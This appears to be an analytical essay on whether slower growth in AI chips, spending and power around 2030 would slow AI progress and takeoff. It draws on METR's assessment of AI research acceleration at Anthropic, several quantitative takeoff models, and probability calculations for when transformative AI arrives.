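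This shows that AI can progress quickly while training runs grow slowly. But the compute available for experiments was growing much faster during those years, and in Whitfill and colleagues' second equation, experiments drive algorithmic progress. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. We can therefore infer little from his evidence about how quickly AI would progress if the whole fleet of chips grew by only 1.5× a year.

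The pace of progress has not closely followed compute either. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, grew almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two years before. The speedup began in April 2024. Time horizon growth sped up by 40% around October of that year.

OpenAI's compute grew 3.7× in 2024 and 4.4× in 2025. Under the proportional rule, that difference is far too small to explain the acceleration in AI progress. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with greater use of reinforcement learning.

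Some of those gains may have been front-loaded. Reinforcement learning began as a small part of training, so developers could increase the compute they used for it much faster than their total compute. That source of growth shrinks as reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of training compute. Developers would then need another new method to keep algorithmic progress at the same pace.

### METR's findings at Anthropic

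The best evidence that AI can speed up its own development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

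The public evidence for this comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the figures:

| Measure | Speed compared with March 2024–October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9× (95% confidence interval 1.5× to 2.8×) |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4× |

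METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. The index may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

The comparison period for these estimates began just before the acceleration of April 2024, so the new speed-up comes on top of most of the earlier one. If we multiply the two speed-ups, using METR's lower figure for all developers, frontier models in 2026 were improving roughly 2.7 times as fast as in 2022–2024. This calculation is rough because Anthropic and Epoch AI use different versions of the index.

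*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration in AI progress. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

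Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, including Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress and its analysis of bottlenecks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that progress across Anthropic's public models could be read as a single jump with Claude Mythos, and that a sustained acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included.

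AI also cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life". Research at Anthropic in 2026 was therefore still far from the full automation in the table above.

### How much of the speed-up came from compute

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the overall pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The reasoning runs as follows:

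1. Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms. If compute is growing no faster than before, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast to double the total. Cotra uses 2–3×.
2. Algorithmic research needs both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and AI increases only the labour, labour has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up, or 4–9×.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. After some months of this, the required increase in labour is perhaps 10×.

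Anthropic's staff informally report that AI speeds up their work about 12×, which is close to Cotra's estimate, but people are poor judges of their own productivity.

On this account, a tenfold increase in research labour only doubles the pace of progress, because compute still limits experiments. The increase in labour also has to keep growing to maintain the new pace, and it would have to grow even faster if growth in experimental compute slowed.

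Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks Cotra and METR give AI too much credit. If AI makes researchers much more productive, the company has a strong reason to buy more compute to test their ideas. Tadepalli uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

Increasing labour tenfold while keeping compute the same makes software progress 3.5 times as fast. Increasing both tenfold makes it ten times as fast, and compute then accounts for 45% of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50% after counting the R&D compute that Anthropic would have added.

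This is consistent with METR's finding about training compute, because a company can run far more experiments without making its training runs grow any faster. But it contradicts the estimate that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration. It also makes the acceleration less likely to continue if hardware growth slows, since much of the acceleration came from a supply of chips that could not keep growing as fast.

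Anthropic's spending gives Tadepalli some support. According to Epoch AI, the company was reportedly set to double its compute spending from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second. It then spent nearly $10 billion in the third. Much of this must have gone to serving customers, because Anthropic's revenue was rising just as quickly.

Over a longer period, Anthropic's spending growth rose less, from about 4× a year between 2023 and 2025 to a little under 5× a year between 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. If R&D received a constant share of that spending, the proportional rule would predict progress only 10–15% faster. Doubling the pace would have required R&D compute to grow about 16× a year. Compute probably contributed to the acceleration, but it can explain most of the acceleration only if Anthropic also moved a much larger share of its chips to research.

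### Algorithms that work better at scale

Slower compute growth could also reduce the value of algorithms that companies have already found. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations one at a time from small models and measured the loss in efficiency. Together, those innovations explained a gain of less than 10×. The researchers estimated that other innovations in the literature added less than another 10×, which left most of the 22,000× unexplained.

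Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of different sizes and found that some innovations become more valuable as compute increases. The largest of these was replacing LSTMs, older language models that read text one word at a time, with the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The transformer's advantage is modest in small models and very large in frontier models. By extrapolating to frontier scale, they could account for a gain of 6,930×, most of it from this one change.

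If a method's advantage grows with compute, measured algorithmic progress at the frontier would slow when compute growth slows, even if people were inventing new methods as fast as ever. Suppose a new method is twice as efficient as the old one at 10^20 operations, and its advantage grows in proportion to compute^0.2. At 10^25 operations it is 20 times as efficient. The advantage rises 27% a year without any new ideas when compute grows 3.3× a year, but only 9% when compute grows 1.55× a year.

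This is good evidence that past estimates of algorithmic progress partly measured the growth of compute, but it is weaker evidence about current progress because the study ends in 2023, before reasoning models. Anthropic's recent gains also came at a nearly constant training scale, which would be hard to explain if all important innovations needed much larger runs. It is still unclear whether researchers could have found these innovations without large experiments.

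In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to answer this using data on staff and research compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between the two, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is near zero, research needs both in fixed proportions, like drivers and lorries. If it is above one, a company with plenty of researchers can manage with much less compute.

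The first estimate compares only labour and compute, and gives an elasticity of substitution of about 2.6, so researchers can easily replace chips. The second assumes that useful experiments have to be near the size of frontier models, so they need more compute as those models grow. It gives an elasticity of about zero, so extra AI researchers would add almost nothing unless compute grew too.

An intermediate elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute fits the evidence best. If the elasticity were zero, research would need the two in fixed proportions, and AI assistance could have sped it up only as much as experimental compute allowed. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's experience in 2026. The evidence does not support easy substitution either, since Cotra estimates that a tenfold increase in labour only doubled progress. With an intermediate elasticity, slower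 compute growth would slow AI progress by less than the proportional rule implies, as long as AI keeps taking over more of the research.

### Measurements that could decide between the views

Data on how companies divide their compute would help most, because the disagreement between METR and Tadepalli is largely about how much R&D compute Anthropic added. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on compute allocation and how much AI research AI performs. Several years of these figures, from several companies, would show whether progress follows R&D compute or AI's share of the work. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between safety and capabilities research, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway.

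A company could also run an experiment, as Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill urged in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). For instance, it could give similar teams the same AI tools but very different compute budgets, then test their best ideas on a large model. If teams with a tenth of the compute found nearly as many useful improvements, labour would be a good substitute for chips. If their ideas worked in small models but failed in large ones, the frontier-scale version of Whitfill and Wu's estimate would look right.

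Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after its initial training, before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss trend in November 2026, and Kaplan published Anthropic's in December. If companies also disclosed the compute behind each point on these trends, anyone could calculate how much of the improvement came from better algorithms. But pretraining loss doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, which has probably contributed much of the progress since 2024.

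Revenue growth is a poor guide to the pace of AI progress. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier companies other than Google grew 3.2× in 2024, 4.7× in 2025 and at an annualized 8× early in 2026. The combined rate can rise even if no company speeds up, because Anthropic had been growing about 10× a year and OpenAI 3–4×, so Anthropic makes up a growing share of the total.

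The clearest test of the proportional rule will come when compute growth slows. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, algorithmic progress adjusts to changes in experimental compute within months, although training and releasing new models takes longer. If R&D compute growth fell to 1.55× a year in 2030, the doubling time of time horizons should lengthen to about 19 months by 2031 or 2032. If the doubling time stayed near seven months for two years after such a fall, the rule would be wrong.

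## What slower hardware growth does to models of AI takeoff

Researchers have built several quantitative models of AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating part of AI research to far exceeding human abilities. None of the five best-known models extends the recent growth of compute indefinitely. In four of them, compute growth slows or depends on how much people invest, and the fifth runs only to December 2027.

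### Spending caps and ramp-ups

Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used comparisons with the human brain and evolution to estimate how much compute it would take to train human-level AI. Cotra then projected when a company could afford that much compute. In the projection, spending on the largest training run reaches about $4 billion in 2030 and can never exceed 0.25% of world output.

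In Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), spending, price-performance and algorithmic efficiency each grow about 1.32× a year at first. Once spending reaches the cap, it grows only about 3% a year, in line with the economy. The compute of the largest training run therefore grows 1.75× a year before the cap and 1.36× after it. Davidson calculates that a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute takes 11 years at the earlier rates and 15 at the later ones.

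Cotra's later rate is close to the 1.4× a year that Nesov expects after 2028. The main difference is the date, since spending that starts at $4 billion in 2030 and grows 1.32× a year doesn't reach the cap until the late 2040s.

Davidson's own model, the Full Takeoff Model, has a more complicated path that includes a moment he calls "wake up", when governments, investors and chipmakers realise that AI could produce tens of trillions of dollars a year. After that, he expects money to matter less than how fast the world can make chips. He guesses that the number of chips would grow about 1.25× a year, based partly on munitions production in the Second World War, which grew between 1.2× and 1.6× a year in most of the countries he examined. He expects chips to be harder to scale up than munitions because their supply chain is more complex.

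The largest training run can grow faster than the world total for a while by taking a larger share of it. Davidson puts the ceiling at about a tenth of what all the world's chips could do in a year, for example 30% of them running for four months. Converted from his continuous rates to yearly growth factors, his central estimates are:

| Period after "wake up" | World compute | Compute of the largest training run |
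|---|---|---|
| While the largest run's share is rising | 1.6× a year | 3.4× a year |
| Once the share has reached its ceiling | 1.6× | 1.6× |
| Once extra hardware research has paid off | 3.0× | 3.0× |

The last row comes from hardware research. Davidson finds that each doubling of cumulative chip research has doubled price-performance about 5.2 times. He expects research spending to grow about 1.2× a year after "wake up", which would eventually improve price-performance 2.4× a year. But new research at first adds little to the decades of work already done, so he expects a lag of more than ten years. Growth in the model starts fast, slows sharply and then speeds up again, which is far from a steady exponential.

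### What the headroom does to Davidson's takeoff

Davidson measures takeoff from the point when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to the point when it could automate all of them. His best guess, in the abstract on Open Philanthropy's website, is that the second point requires 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* reports a median date of 2045 for full automation and a median takeoff of 3.6 years.

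We can use his rates to see how much depends on headroom. Leave out any help from AI, and let algorithms improve 1.36× a year, his central estimate:

| How far the largest run's share can still rise when takeoff begins | Time to increase effective compute 10,000-fold |
|---|---|
| 100-fold | 6.0 years |
| 10-fold | 8.9 years |
| Not at all | 11.8 years |

AI's contribution to research lowers the simulated median to 3.6 years, but the order stays the same. A company that has used up its headroom when takeoff begins has to wait for new factories and better chips. Davidson points out that scaling up training runs early would therefore prevent the most abrupt kind of takeoff, in which one company buys most of the world's AI chips for a year and trains a model with 100 times the compute of any before it. But he also notes that larger runs today might bring "wake up" forward and leave less time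 to prepare.

The buildout since 2023 has used up headroom in spending and chip production, but much less in the size of training runs. The roughly 40 million H100e that existed in autumn 2026 could do about 1.3×10^30 operations in a year at their full rated 16-bit speed. A tenth of that is about 250 times the compute used to train Grok 4. No company controls enough chips to use all of this headroom, but developers have left more of it than Davidson expected, since he thought the largest run would have room to grow only 10-fold to 100-fold by 2030.

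### Letting investors decide

Davidson sets the growth of investment by hand. The model in Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) instead calculates how much the world should invest. An imaginary planner divides world output between consumption, ordinary capital and AI in the way that gives people the most consumption over time. More AI investment automates more tasks, which raises output and leaves more to invest.

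The world's compute then changes according to

change in compute = investment × price-performance − 30% of the stock a year

where the 30% allows for chips that fail. Fast growth also raises the cost of every chip. If x is the compute added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock, the default settings in Epoch AI's documentation multiply the average cost of new compute by

((1 + 2x)^4 − 1) ÷ 8x

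Keeping the stock constant then costs 2.3 times the basic price of the chips. Growth of 1.4× a year costs 5 times the basic price, and growth of 2.6× a year, the latest real rate, costs 15 times. The slowdown in GATE therefore happens when faster growth costs more than it is worth, not on a fixed date, and the planner can postpone it by paying more.

With the default settings, the planner in the GATE model immediately invests 20% of world output in AI, nearly $20 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE*. The hyperscalers' capital expenditure in 2026 is about 4% of that amount. Epoch AI advises against reading the results as precise predictions, and in *AI and explosive growth redux* it calls the model's default forecast of 23% economic growth in 2027 extremely unlikely.

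An optional setting makes investors more cautious. In one of Epoch AI's examples, investors start out believing there is a 50% chance that AI can never automate more than half of all tasks, and they drop that belief only when AI passes the halfway point. They invest less before then and more afterwards, so compute grows slowly at first and faster later. This resembles Edelman and Ho's description of investors who wait for results before paying for the next step. Users can also simulate a hardware slowdown by making compute much harder to expand or by lowering the limit on hardware efficiency.

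### The AI 2027 forecast and its successor

Dean's compute forecast for *AI 2027* comes closest to a steady exponential, but it covers less than three years. World compute grows 2.25× a year and the leading company's share grows 1.5×, so the company's compute grows 3.4× a year. By the end of 2027, the largest two or three developers each have 15–20% of the world's compute. If a share of that size kept growing 1.5× a year, it would reach 100% in about four to five years. Dean expected wafer shortages after 2027, but they hardly affect the scenario because AI becomes superintelligent before they begin.

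Hardware matters even less in the takeoff forecast that accompanied the scenario. The forecast held compute constant after AI had automated coding, and each doubling of the pace of research took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. A hardware slowdown at that stage could not change the result because the forecast already assumed no growth in compute. It also treated labour as the only input to research, so fewer experiments could not slow progress either.

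The AI Futures Project replaced these forecasts in December 2025 with the AI Futures Model, which includes chip growth and experiments. The project expected the leading company's compute and staff to grow more slowly than before, which moved its median date for AI that outperforms the best human coders about a year later. Including experiment compute added roughly another year. The project's lowered estimate of 300 GW of AI chips in 2030 implies that power use grows about 1.6× a year on average from the end of 2025, with slower growth closer to 2030.

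In this model, coding labour and experiment compute are slightly poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.87. How much unlimited coding labour could speed up research is very uncertain, with a 90% interval from 2× to 201×. Takeoff, measured from the full automation of coding to superintelligence, could take more than six and a half years. In the project's sensitivity analysis, one factor that could stretch it that far is how much research slows when a company has only a tenth as much compute for experiments.

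The 2026 update kept the December compute projections, although one of its forecasters had come to expect more capital expenditure. It also added a requirement that a company train a new model before benefiting from an improved algorithm. This gave scarce hardware another way to slow takeoff and made very fast takeoffs less likely.

### A small model of takeoff

These models differ in so many ways that it is hard to compare how a slowdown affects each of them. A much smaller model can isolate the effect of its timing. It has three relationships:

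effective compute = compute × software efficiency

software efficiency = (all research done so far)^1.25

yearly research ∝ compute, until AI has fully automated research

The exponent of 1.25 is Davidson's central estimate of the returns to software research. He started from an image-recognition benchmark on which algorithms became 1.7× as efficient each year while research inputs grew about 1.2×, which implies an exponent of about 2.5. He halved this estimate because researchers can improve faster on a benchmark they can test against than on a goal nobody has reached. He considers values from 0.8 to 5 possible, and found that an exponent of 2.5 would bring full automation forward by about three years.

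The last relationship has the same effect as the proportional rule of Whitfill and colleagues. When compute grows 3× a year, software becomes 3.9× as efficient each year and effective compute grows nearly 12×. When compute grows 1.4× a year, effective compute eventually grows only 2.1×.

After full automation, the result depends on whether AI researchers can replace experiments:

- **Good substitutes.** Research is proportional to the number of AI researchers the company can run, which is proportional to compute × software efficiency. Better software therefore supplies more researchers.
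- **Poor substitutes.** Research remains proportional to compute alone, because extra researchers have nothing to test their ideas on.

Suppose AI automates a substantial part of AI research when effective compute reaches 100 times its starting level, and all of it at 10,000 times. Takeoff ends after another 1,000-fold increase. These thresholds are arbitrary but the same in every case. At full automation, AI initially does as much research as the human staff did, so the pace of research does not jump at that point.

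Compute growth either stays at 3× a year, falls to 1.4× at the start (year 0), or falls to 1.4× on the day of full automation:

| Compute growth | Partial automation | Full automation | End of takeoff, good substitutes | End of takeoff, poor substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× throughout | year 1.9 | year 3.7 | year 4.9 | year 6.5 |
| Slows at full automation | 1.9 | 3.7 | 5.6 | 11.0 |
| Slows at the start | 4.4 | 10.2 | 14.1 | 19.3 |

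### Slowing before automation

The early slowdown delays the start of takeoff by two and a half years and lengthens the gap between partial and full automation from 1.9 years to 5.8. Both steps require a 100-fold increase in effective compute, but the later one takes longer because software progress slows gradually. In the first year after compute growth falls, software still becomes 2.8× as efficient because the company is doing a lot of research relative to all its earlier research. This effect has mostly faded by the time AI automates part of research.

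The period in which AI can do some research but still needs people would therefore last longer, leaving more time to study systems similar to the first fully automated researchers. Davidson considers such work especially valuable for safety, because it lets people study AI that closely resembles dangerous systems before those systems exist.

The small model exaggerates this gap because it leaves out any speedup from AI before research is fully automated. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that partial automation can already make research considerably faster. In Davidson's model, AI has a noticeable effect on software progress, compared with rising investment, once it has automated about 25% of cognitive tasks. Including this earlier speedup would shorten the gap in every row, probably by the most years where the gap is longest.

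The early slowdown also makes the rest of takeoff slower, even if AI researchers can replace experiments. Going from full automation to the end of takeoff takes 3.8 years, compared with 1.9 if compute growth slows only at full automation. The company has the same effective compute in both cases, and so the same number of AI researchers. But with the early slowdown, it has only about half as many chips and makes up the difference with more efficient software. Its research is also growing from a lower level relative to the work already done.

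One forecaster at the AI Futures Project has suggested the opposite, that a later takeoff might be extremely fast because so much compute would have accumulated by then. This depends on why takeoff is delayed. If researchers lack some essential idea, chips accumulate while they look for it, and takeoff can be abrupt once they find it. A delay caused by a chip shortage would leave less accumulated compute to use.

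### Slowing after automation

When AI researchers are good substitutes for experiments, a slowdown at full automation adds only about eight months. Even if compute stopped growing altogether at that point, the final 1,000-fold increase would take 2.7 years, rather than the 1.2 years it would take if compute grew 3× a year. The company keeps the chips it has already installed, and each software improvement lets those chips run more or better AI researchers.

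The number of AI researchers could be very large. Dean estimated that at the end of 2027 a leading company could use just 6% of its compute to run about a million superintelligent AIs, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. Davidson calculates that if the first AI that can do every cognitive task took four months to train, a tenth of the chips used for training could run around 100 million copies to do software research. He estimates that these copies would double software efficiency in about a month, but warns that a shortage of compute for experiments could become important at that speed.

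If AI researchers are poor substitutes for experiments, a late slowdown adds four and a half years, and a complete halt in compute growth would stretch the last stage to more than two centuries. Adding researchers doesn't help in that case, and each software gain takes more experiments than the last. This possibility is hard to dismiss because Dean himself expected the company to use 35% of its compute on experiments, about six times as much as on running the AI researchers who design them.

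Even if labour substitutes well for experiments, a late slowdown is unimportant only if software progress feeds back strongly on itself, which requires an exponent above 1. At 0.8, the bottom of Davidson's range, progress relies more on new chips, so the last stage takes 4.9 years with a slowdown and 2.2 without one, even if labour can fully replace experiments.

The evidence on substitution in the previous section points to something between the two extremes. If the exponent is 1.25, a late slowdown would then delay the end of takeoff by between eight months and four and a half years. The early slowdown delays it much more in both cases, by nine years if labour can replace experiments and by nearly thirteen if it can't.

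The timing of the slowdown therefore matters more than its size. If AI fully automates research before limits on spending, chip production and power slow compute growth around 2030, the existing stock of compute may be enough to sustain takeoff. If automation is still some way off by then, developers have to reach it with human researchers and slower hardware growth.

### Whether AI could lift the hardware limits

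AI could also speed up hardware progress by designing better chips and helping to build factories. Better designs would come sooner than new factories. But it is unclear how much the extra research would achieve if, for example, AI increased the labour going into hardware research tenfold overnight.

On Davidson's figures, each year's research currently adds about 5% to all the research done so far, so ten times as much research in a year would add about 50%. Price-performance doubles 5.2 times for each doubling of total research, so chips would become about 8× as cost-effective in that year. This assumes that ten times as many researchers would achieve ten times as much, which they probably would not, because many would duplicate each other's work or have to wait for results.

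Epoch AI allows for this in GATE by assuming that the pace of progress rises with labour to the power of 0.4, so ten times the labour makes research only 2.5 times as fast. Chips would then become about 2× as cost-effective each year at first, instead of 1.3×. The 0.4 comes from data on the chess program Stockfish, which is thin evidence about semiconductor research. Still, 2× seems a much safer guess than 8×, since chip researchers also have to manufacture and test what they design. Physical limits should not slow progress soon. Epoch AI puts the limit for current chip technology at about 100,000 times the present price-performance.

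Better chips take time to raise total compute because they improve only new purchases, whereas better software improves every chip already installed. If the world's compute is growing 1.4× a year, the latest year's additions make up 29% of the stock. If each year's new chips are then twice as cost-effective as the last year's and spending stays flat, the stock grows 1.6× in the first year, 1.7× in the second and 1.8× in the third.

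Producing more chips would take longer. Epoch AI cites a study of 635 factory projects from 1990 to 2020, which took between 1.6 and 2.2 years to go from construction to production, depending on the region. The most advanced factories now take longer, and they depend on ASML's supply of machines. In Davidson's model, AI must automate about 45% of cognitive tasks before it has a large effect on growth in the number of chips, compared with 25% for chip efficiency. He estimates that the world's chips would grow only 1.25× a year even with an all-out effort, and he would be surprised by growth above about 1.5×.

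We can add faster hardware to the small model by letting compute grow 1.4× a year for two years after full automation and faster after that:

| Compute growth from two years after full automation | Full automation to end of takeoff, good substitutes | Full automation to end of takeoff, poor substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1.4× | 1.9 years | 7.3 years |
| Rises to 2× | 1.9 years | 5.1 years |
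| Rises to 3× | 1.9 years | 4.1 years |

Faster hardware makes no difference with good substitutes, because takeoff ends before the hardware arrives. With poor substitutes, faster hardware shortens the delay by up to three years. AI's ability to lift the hardware limits therefore matters most when software alone cannot sustain takeoff, and it makes very long takeoffs less likely.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project reached a similar conclusion about their model, which leaves out automated chip research and production. Mainly because of this omission, one of them raised the probability of superintelligence within three years of fully automated coding from 43% to 60%. Another forecaster thought including them would make takeoffs of five years or more quite unlikely.

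Compute growth of 2× a year is easier to defend than 3×. If chips become twice as cost-effective each year, flat spending could produce 2× growth once the newer chips make up most of the stock. Growth of 3× would also require factories to increase their output by half every year, which is at the edge of what Davidson considers possible. The earlier calculation for chip factories suggests that AI doing only office work could not sustain that increase for long.

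If hardware growth slows early, AI's help with chip research arrives too late to prevent most of the delay. AI cannot help much until it has automated a good part of cognitive work, and in the small model partial automation of AI research alone takes 4.4 years. New designs and factories would then take at least two more years, so a slowdown that began in 2030 would last until at least 2036 unless people ended it without AI's help.

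## Whether transformative AI comes soon or not for a long time

Transformative AI means AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. If hardware growth slows around 2030 and AI cannot yet do most AI research by then, the remaining progress could be slow. Some forecasters conclude that transformative AI will come either within a few years or only after a long wait. Their reasoning has four steps:

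1. Nobody knows how much effective compute transformative AI needs, and plausible answers differ by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten).
2. The chance of reaching the required level in a given year therefore depends on how many orders of magnitude developers cover that year.
3. Developers are covering them unusually fast now, but will cover them much more slowly once compute growth slows.
4. A large part of the probability therefore falls in the next few years, and the rest spreads thinly over the decades after.

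### Who makes the argument

Benjamin Todd gives the fullest version of this argument in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours published in March 2025 and he updated in October 2026. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than people. Todd estimates that training compute is growing 4× a year and algorithms are improving 3× a year, so effective compute is growing 12× a year. He expects this to last until at least 2028. After that, compute might grow only about 1.5× a year.

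Todd also argues that if the research workforce has to double every one to three years, companies will eventually run out of talented people to hire. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 by March 2025. He writes that if AI able to contribute to AI research does not arrive before 2028–2032, the probability of it arriving in any given year "decreases substantially".

Todd estimates that two years' worth of progress would take three to five years if compute growth slowed, and five to seven if growth in the research workforce slowed too. Simple arithmetic supports both ranges. The same progress takes 3.3 years if compute grows 1.5× a year and algorithms still improve 3× a year, and 6.8 years if algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth.

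Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* has more conditions. It predicts a long wait for transformative AI only if training models to reason creates no new general abilities and models trained at 2030 levels of compute also fall short of the crucial thresholds.

The AI Futures Project builds the same idea into its forecasts but doesn't present it as a choice between soon and late. According to a reply on its blog, its forecasters might become less certain about the timing if AI seemed further away, because compute and staff grow more slowly in later years, which spreads the remaining probability over more of them.

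### From orders of magnitude to dates

Suppose a developer's compute grows 3.5× a year, about Nesov's rate, and its algorithms improve 3×. Effective compute then grows 10.5× a year, or 1.02 orders of magnitude. If hardware growth falls to 1.4× a year, there are two cases:

- **Software holds its pace.** Effective compute grows 4.2× a year, or 0.62 orders of magnitude.
- **Software slows in proportion.** Effective compute grows about 1.9× a year, or 0.27 orders of magnitude.

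If every order of magnitude is equally likely to contain the threshold, the yearly chance of crossing it drops by about 40% in the first case and 73% in the second. If software improves faster, at 6× a year (the higher of Ho and colleagues' two estimates), the first drop is only 30%.

Turning this into dates requires a prior, meaning a probability for each possible threshold. Suppose each of the next ten orders of magnitude after the end of 2026 has an 8% chance of containing it. The other 20% covers higher thresholds and the possibility that no amount of compute is enough. If growth slows at the end of 2030, the chance of transformative AI is:

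| By the end of | No slowdown | Only hardware slows | Hardware and software slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 2030 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2032 | 49% | 43% | 37% |
| 2035 | 74% | 58% | 44% |
| 2040 | 80% | 80% | 55% |
| 2050 | 80% | 80% | 77% |

Consistent with the argument, the last column puts a third of the probability in the four years to 2030 and spreads the next third over about fifteen years. If software progress doesn't slow, little probability is left after 2040, because developers cover all ten orders of magnitude by then.

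The difference is even larger for someone who reaches the end of 2030 without seeing transformative AI. By then, developers have ruled out four orders of magnitude, which raises the chance that the threshold lies in any given one of the others from 8% to 12%. The chance for 2031 is then 7.4% if only hardware slows, slightly below the 8.2% for 2027, and 3.3% if software slows too. The argument therefore depends on algorithmic progress slowing along with hardware, and the evidence is most divided on that point.

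The result also depends heavily on the prior, which nobody can check. With a prior of 15% on each of the next few orders of magnitude of compute, instead of 8%, the chance of transformative AI by 2030 is about 60%. With 3%, it is about 12%. Neither figure depends on what happens to hardware after 2030.

### Whether compute is what is missing

The calculation assumes that enough effective compute would produce transformative AI. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) doubted that developers were scaling up the right thing. They were training models on many separate skills whose results a computer can check, which he argued would be pointless if AI were close to learning the way people do. Six months earlier, in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he had suggested that models' inability to keep learning on the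 job could be a serious bottleneck.

If transformative AI requires an idea that is still missing, its timing depends on how researchers find ideas. The argument is based on orders of magnitude, so it depends on how fast research grows. But a year of one researcher's work might instead have a roughly constant chance of producing the idea. In that case the amount of research matters, and it would stay high after 2030. If research effort had grown 1.8× a year, about as fast as OpenAI's staff between 2021 and 2025, and then stopped growing, as much research would be done in the next two years or so as in all the years before.

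According to Todd, advances as fundamental as deep learning or the transformer come about once a decade. At that rate, the chance of at least one more is about 40% within five years and 63% within ten, although it might not be the one needed for transformative AI. But Todd expects researchers to keep finding new sources of progress as long as compute and talent keep growing. If so, discoveries would become rarer after 2030, when compute growth is projected to slow. There have been too few fundamental advances to tell whether slower growth would have this effect, and researchers made nearly all of them while compute was growing fast.

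Other missing skills may require time more than compute or ideas. Todd lists the possibility that AI cannot learn many important tasks without years of data from real workplaces. Companies could keep collecting that data even if their stock of chips grew slowly, and the stock in the early 2030s will be far larger than today's. AI's effects on the economy also lag behind its abilities, because businesses take years to reorganise around a new technology. Both delays would make transformative AI less likely in the next few years and more likely in the 2030s, when it is unlikely to arrive according to the argument.

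### One curve or two clusters

The calculation gives one cluster of likely dates with a long tail, not the two separate clusters that "soon or not for a long time" suggests. The chance that transformative AI arrives in a given year is the probability per order of magnitude of compute multiplied by the number of orders of magnitude covered that year. With a flat prior, that chance drops after 2030, when compute growth slows, and never rises again.

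Even the step disappears if the slowdown is gradual. If coverage falls from 1.02 to 0.27 in six equal steps between 2029 and 2034, the chance of transformative AI is 30% by the end of 2030 and 47% by the end of 2035, compared with 33% and 44% for the sudden slowdown. Progress would probably take some time to slow in any case. A commenter on Nesov's post guessed, with low confidence, that if companies stopped adding compute and staff altogether, the pace of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve.

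AI's help with research would also postpone the drop. In the case where both hardware and software slow, the yearly chance would stay at about 8 percentage points through 2032 and then fall to 2 if AI could restore the old pace of progress once developers were within two orders of magnitude of the threshold. If AI made progress faster than it had ever been, the yearly chance would be higher in the two years before the drop, and the drop would be sharper.

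A clear second cluster would require a prior with two peaks. Someone might think, for example, that today's methods will either succeed with a little more compute or need a replacement that is decades away. That view may be reasonable, but it is about ideas, and a hardware slowdown adds little to it. Todd treats his division into scenarios as a simplification and expects progress to slow gradually rather than halt.

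### What the results of 2026 change

When Nesov wrote in 2025, it was unclear whether reasoning training gave models new abilities or only made them better at using the ones they had. In one experiment he cites, trained models solved more problems than the original models when each had only a few attempts, but the original models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the benchmark. Nesov expected this uncertainty to be mostly resolved by 2028.

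OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra saturated the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark in September 2026, and in October AI solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics, many of them decades old. These results are hard to explain if training only brings out what the original model could already do in a few hundred attempts. One of Nesov's two conditions for a long wait has therefore become much less likely, at least where a computer can check the answers.

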